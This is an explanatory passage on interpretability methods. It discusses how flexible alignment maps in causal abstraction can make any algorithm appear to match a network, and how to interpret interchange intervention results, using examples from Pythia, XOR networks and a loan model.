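Suppose a hypothesis passes every check so far. The swaps succeed on new inputs, the score is far above what the same search finds in a random network, and no group of inputs stands out as a failure. How strongly these results support the claim that the network runs the algorithm depends largely on the alignment map, the function that re-expresses the activations before anyone swaps parts of them. In DAS this map is a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one.

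### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task perfectly matches every algorithm that solves it. Finding a match would then say nothing about how the network works. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images.
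- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network gets every input right.

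Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. In a small trained network, they checked 1,280,000 inputs and found no two with the same activations.

The addition network shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose the base is (1, 3, 5) and the source is (4, 5, 6), and we want one coordinate for the partial sum x + y and another for z. The map gives each input a unique code number and writes it in both coordinates, so the base becomes (135, 135) and the source (456, 456). Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can compute x + y from the first and z from the second.

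Swapping the first coordinate gives (456, 135). No input produces this pair, so the map can turn it back into any activations not already assigned to another pair. The algorithm predicts 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, so we pick activations that make the network output 14. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. A tiny change to them leaves the output the same, so there are enough for every pair to have its own.

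If the hypothesis were that the first coordinate holds y + z, the map would turn the same pair into activations that give 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. The map does the arithmetic, and the network only has to be able to output the result.

This map doesn't break any rule of causal reasoning. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that re-describing a model through a reversible map always gives an exact transformation of the original, so ruling out this map requires a criterion from outside the definition of exact transformation.

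### Matching networks that can't do the task

The theorem matters more because such maps can be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them using reversible neural networks, whose steps can be undone exactly. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations gave much lower scores at the third layer than at earlier ones, as in the original study. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the scores were close to perfect at every layer, so the apparent finding about where the network stores the two relations disappeared.

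A version of the network with random weights can't do the task, but the most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 80% on it. Guessing would give about 50%.

More strikingly, Sutter and colleagues found that a non-linear map gave an IIA of 100% for randomly initialised language models. This held for all four sizes of Pythia model they used, from 31 to 410 million parameters, although only the two largest ever learn the task. The task is the same kind of sentence completion as in the GPT-2 experiment with Mary and John, where the model has to name the person who receives something. The algorithm's only variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named.

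These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The matches also can't be exact, because swapping an input with itself changes nothing, whatever the map, and a random model would still give its own, often wrong, answer. The perfect scores cover only the swaps tested, nearly all of which are presumably between different inputs. Reporting the network's ordinary accuracy beside its IIA, as Sutter and colleagues do, makes this kind of mismatch easy to spot.

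Linear maps gave more sensible results. The largest Pythia model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. The IIA for linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, whereas the IIA for an eight-layer non-linear map was close to 100% throughout training. But even for linear maps, IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the maps may have learned a little of the task themselves.

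Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in other ways, but with more complex maps, the researcher may find variables that the map itself created. There is no principled way to choose how complex the maps should be. Researchers had a similar argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it.

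### Testing the map on new names

One reply is that the theorem only shows that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of swaps or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues agree, and describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

Their own follow-up supports this reply. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but the names in them could also appear in the training sentences, and the non-linear map worked on both the trained and random versions of the largest model. When they used different names for testing, the non-linear map still scored 100% on the trained version but no longer worked on the random one. The linear map also did fairly well on the trained version.

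Testing on new inputs can reveal that a map has memorised its training data, but not that it has learned the task itself. The objects in the hierarchical equality task are random vectors, so the test objects were new, and the maps still scored over 80% on a random network. Equality is a simple rule, which a flexible map can presumably learn and apply to vectors it has never seen.

### Can linear maps tell two algorithms apart?

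The other reply is to keep the maps linear and treat linearity as an assumption to test. Sutter and colleagues tested it on networks for which they knew the right algorithm. Each input has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the second pair and at least one other pair match. One algorithm has a variable for "first and second pairs both match" and another for "second and third pairs both match". The other algorithm has a variable for "second pair matches" and another for "first or third pair matches".

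Interchange intervention training was used to make one network follow the first algorithm and another follow the second, and both networks were then searched for both algorithms. The table gives approximate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for linear maps from the second layer onwards. A location with no effect would score about 0.50.

| Network trained to follow | IIA, first algorithm | IIA, second algorithm |
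|---|---|---|
| First algorithm | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Second algorithm | 0.65 | 1.00 |

With non-linear maps, the differences almost vanished, and both algorithms appeared to fit both networks.

This is good evidence that linear maps can distinguish between algorithms when the network stores the variables linearly. But the training had placed each variable in its own neurons, so linear maps were bound to suit these networks. We can't infer that ordinary training stores variables in the same way.

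A neural network doesn't always store a causal variable in a linear subspace. Geiger and colleagues, in their work on computational explanation, describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. The direction of a vector encodes the symbol, and its length encodes the position. If a symbol appears twice, both copies lie on the same line, so no subspace can separate them. However, they say that nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. The circles that Llama uses for numbers and months wouldn't count as non-linear storage, since a circle fits in a plane and a rotation can isolate that plane.

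So linear maps are a reasonable default for language models, but someone should keep looking for exceptions.

### Is running an algorithm enough to explain a network?

Hilary Putnam and John Searle made a version of this argument long before anyone applied it to neural networks. They argued that under a loose enough definition of computation, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Many philosophers, including David Chalmers, hoped to avoid this conclusion by requiring the object's parts to have the right causal relations. Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as a stronger version of the old argument, because the matches it produces satisfy those causal requirements.

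They give the example of a small circuit that solves the shapes task, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The circuit computes the answer in a single step from all four shapes. It also computes whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses that result, so changing it has no effect on the output.

We can now describe the circuit with two new variables, whether the first pair matches and whether that result equals the final answer. The second variable always indicates whether the second pair matches, even though the circuit never computes this separately. If both pairs match and we change the first variable to "no match" while keeping the second fixed, we also have to change the circuit's stored answer to "false", which is what the two-step algorithm predicts. Every swap succeeds under this description.

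Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the two-step algorithm in a minimal sense, since we can use the algorithm to work out how to control the circuit, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. We usually want to know how a system will behave on new inputs or after further training, and an algorithm helps with this only if its variables correspond to something the system uses. For example, if a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces by the two-step method, we expect the same method to work for arrows pointing up or down. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and others (2025), who found that variables identified with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as the price question in Turkish lira.

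This distinction is sensible, but they also suggest that, for one fixed behaviour of one system, we could hardly ask more of an explanation than this kind of control. That standard seems too weak. It would be misleading to explain the circuit's output of "true" by saying that it compared the results for the two pairs, because it made no such comparison.

They also find it somewhat reassuring that even reversible networks with several layers failed to learn the maps. That was true for one of the hypotheses about hierarchical equality, but the search usually succeeded for the others and for the Pythia models.

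### Two algorithms in one network

Simple maps don't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to test every group of neurons, without any rotation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of the inputs p and q is true. Both of the algorithms they tried matched this network perfectly, in a total of 159 different arrangements.

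A similar hand-built network shows how this can happen. The first layer records whether either input is true, whether both are, and the value of p. The second layer computes "p only" as p − both, and "q only" as either − p. The network adds these two numbers and answers "true" if the total is more than 0.5.

| p, q | Either | Both | Copy of p | p only | q only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
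| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One hypothesis is that the network computes "either, but not both". With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, swapping "either" should change the answer to "false". In the network, "p only" stays at 1 and "q only" becomes 0 − 1 = −1, so the total is 0 and the answer is "false", as predicted. The other hypothesis is that the network computes "p only, or q only". Swapping "p only" between the same inputs also gives a total of 0, as this hypothesis predicts. The network's answers match both hypotheses on every other swap as well, so each has an IIA of 1.00.

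In this network, the conflict is mild because the two algorithms describe successive layers, so we can accept both. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible even when they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so a figure like 159 overstates the disagreement. But a researcher who tested only one hypothesis and got a perfect score could easily think it was a complete explanation of the network.

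The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 among networks with at least one. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. The number of matches fell when a network had to learn several logical functions at once, up to about four. This offers some hope for language models, which must do many things with the same neurons. Tasks with two true-or-false inputs also constrain an explanation very little, while something like the entailment tree constrains it much more. Still, Méloux and colleagues are right that someone needs to show that the problem goes away in larger models.

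Several good explanations of a network may be as useful as one if the goal is to predict or control it. Physicists, for example, keep two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Having several explanations matters more when an explanation is supposed to give the actual reason for a decision.

### Inputs that always agree

A match can also be perfect because the test inputs vary too little. Suppose a lender's network receives an applicant's income and credit rating, each either high or low. It copies the income to an internal unit and approves the loan if that unit is high. In the lender's data, income and credit rating are always both high or both low.

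The hypothesis that the unit holds the credit rating is false. But there are only two kinds of applicant, which give four ordered pairs of base and source, and the hypothesis correctly predicts the result of swapping the unit in all four. If all four combinations of income and rating occurred, it would be right for only half of the 16 pairs.

The false hypothesis gives the wrong reason even for applicants in the original data. It implies that someone with a low income and a low rating was refused a loan because of the rating, which the network never used. Restricting the hypothesis to cases where income and rating agree would make its predictions correct, but the reason would still be wrong.

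The remedy is to change one fact at a time, even if this creates an applicant unlike any in the data. Raising only the rating leaves the decision at "no", which refutes the hypothesis. The same approach worked for the handwritten digits whose colour tracked their size. A formal definition of abstraction will rule out the false hypothesis only if it allows inputs unlike those in the data.

No finite set of tests can prove how a network behaves on every input, because it could behave one way on every tested input and differently on the next. A claim about how a network works therefore always depends on an assumption about which untested inputs are similar enough to the tested ones for the claim to hold.

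### When the search finds nothing

If a search doesn't find a match, the network may still represent the variable. The original study of hierarchical equality found no good match among groups of neurons, but found one after rotating the network's activations.

Training a map can also fail. When Sutter and colleagues trained one for the smallest random Pythia model, the error barely changed between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps, then suddenly dropped. Anyone who stopped at 5,000 steps would have reported no match. They also tested five versions of the largest model, trained from different random starting points. One had learned the task, but they couldn't find a good map for it, probably because they hadn't tuned the map's training enough.

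They looked more closely at one failure, which concerned the hypothesis that the hierarchical equality network keeps a copy of the first object. Every type of map scored about 50%, including the ten-layer one. Yet no two inputs had the same activations, so the activations had to contain information about the object. When they trained the map on only 1,000 swaps, it got over 99% of them right. With 1,280,000 swaps, it couldn't get above 55% even on its training data. A perfect map probably exists, but it is too complicated for the reversible network they used.

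At the first layer, inputs with the same two relations could be as little as 0.0006 apart, while the closest inputs with different relations were about 0.011 apart. The network keeps the relations clearly distinct and retains only a little information about the objects. The low score is a better guide to what the network uses than the perfect map would be.

In general, a failed search shows that it found nothing playing the variable's role in the places it covered, using that kind of map and those inputs. The network may use a different algorithm, or it may store the variable non-linearly, or at a token outside the search, as Alpaca probably does with the price limits. If the network stores two copies of the variable, changing one may have little effect.

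A negative result is more convincing if the same search succeeds on a network known to contain the variable. Interchange intervention training can produce such a network. In the test with three pairs of objects, linear maps scored about 1.00 for the algorithm the network was trained to implement, so a weak search is unlikely to explain the scores of 0.65 and 0.75 for the alternative algorithms.
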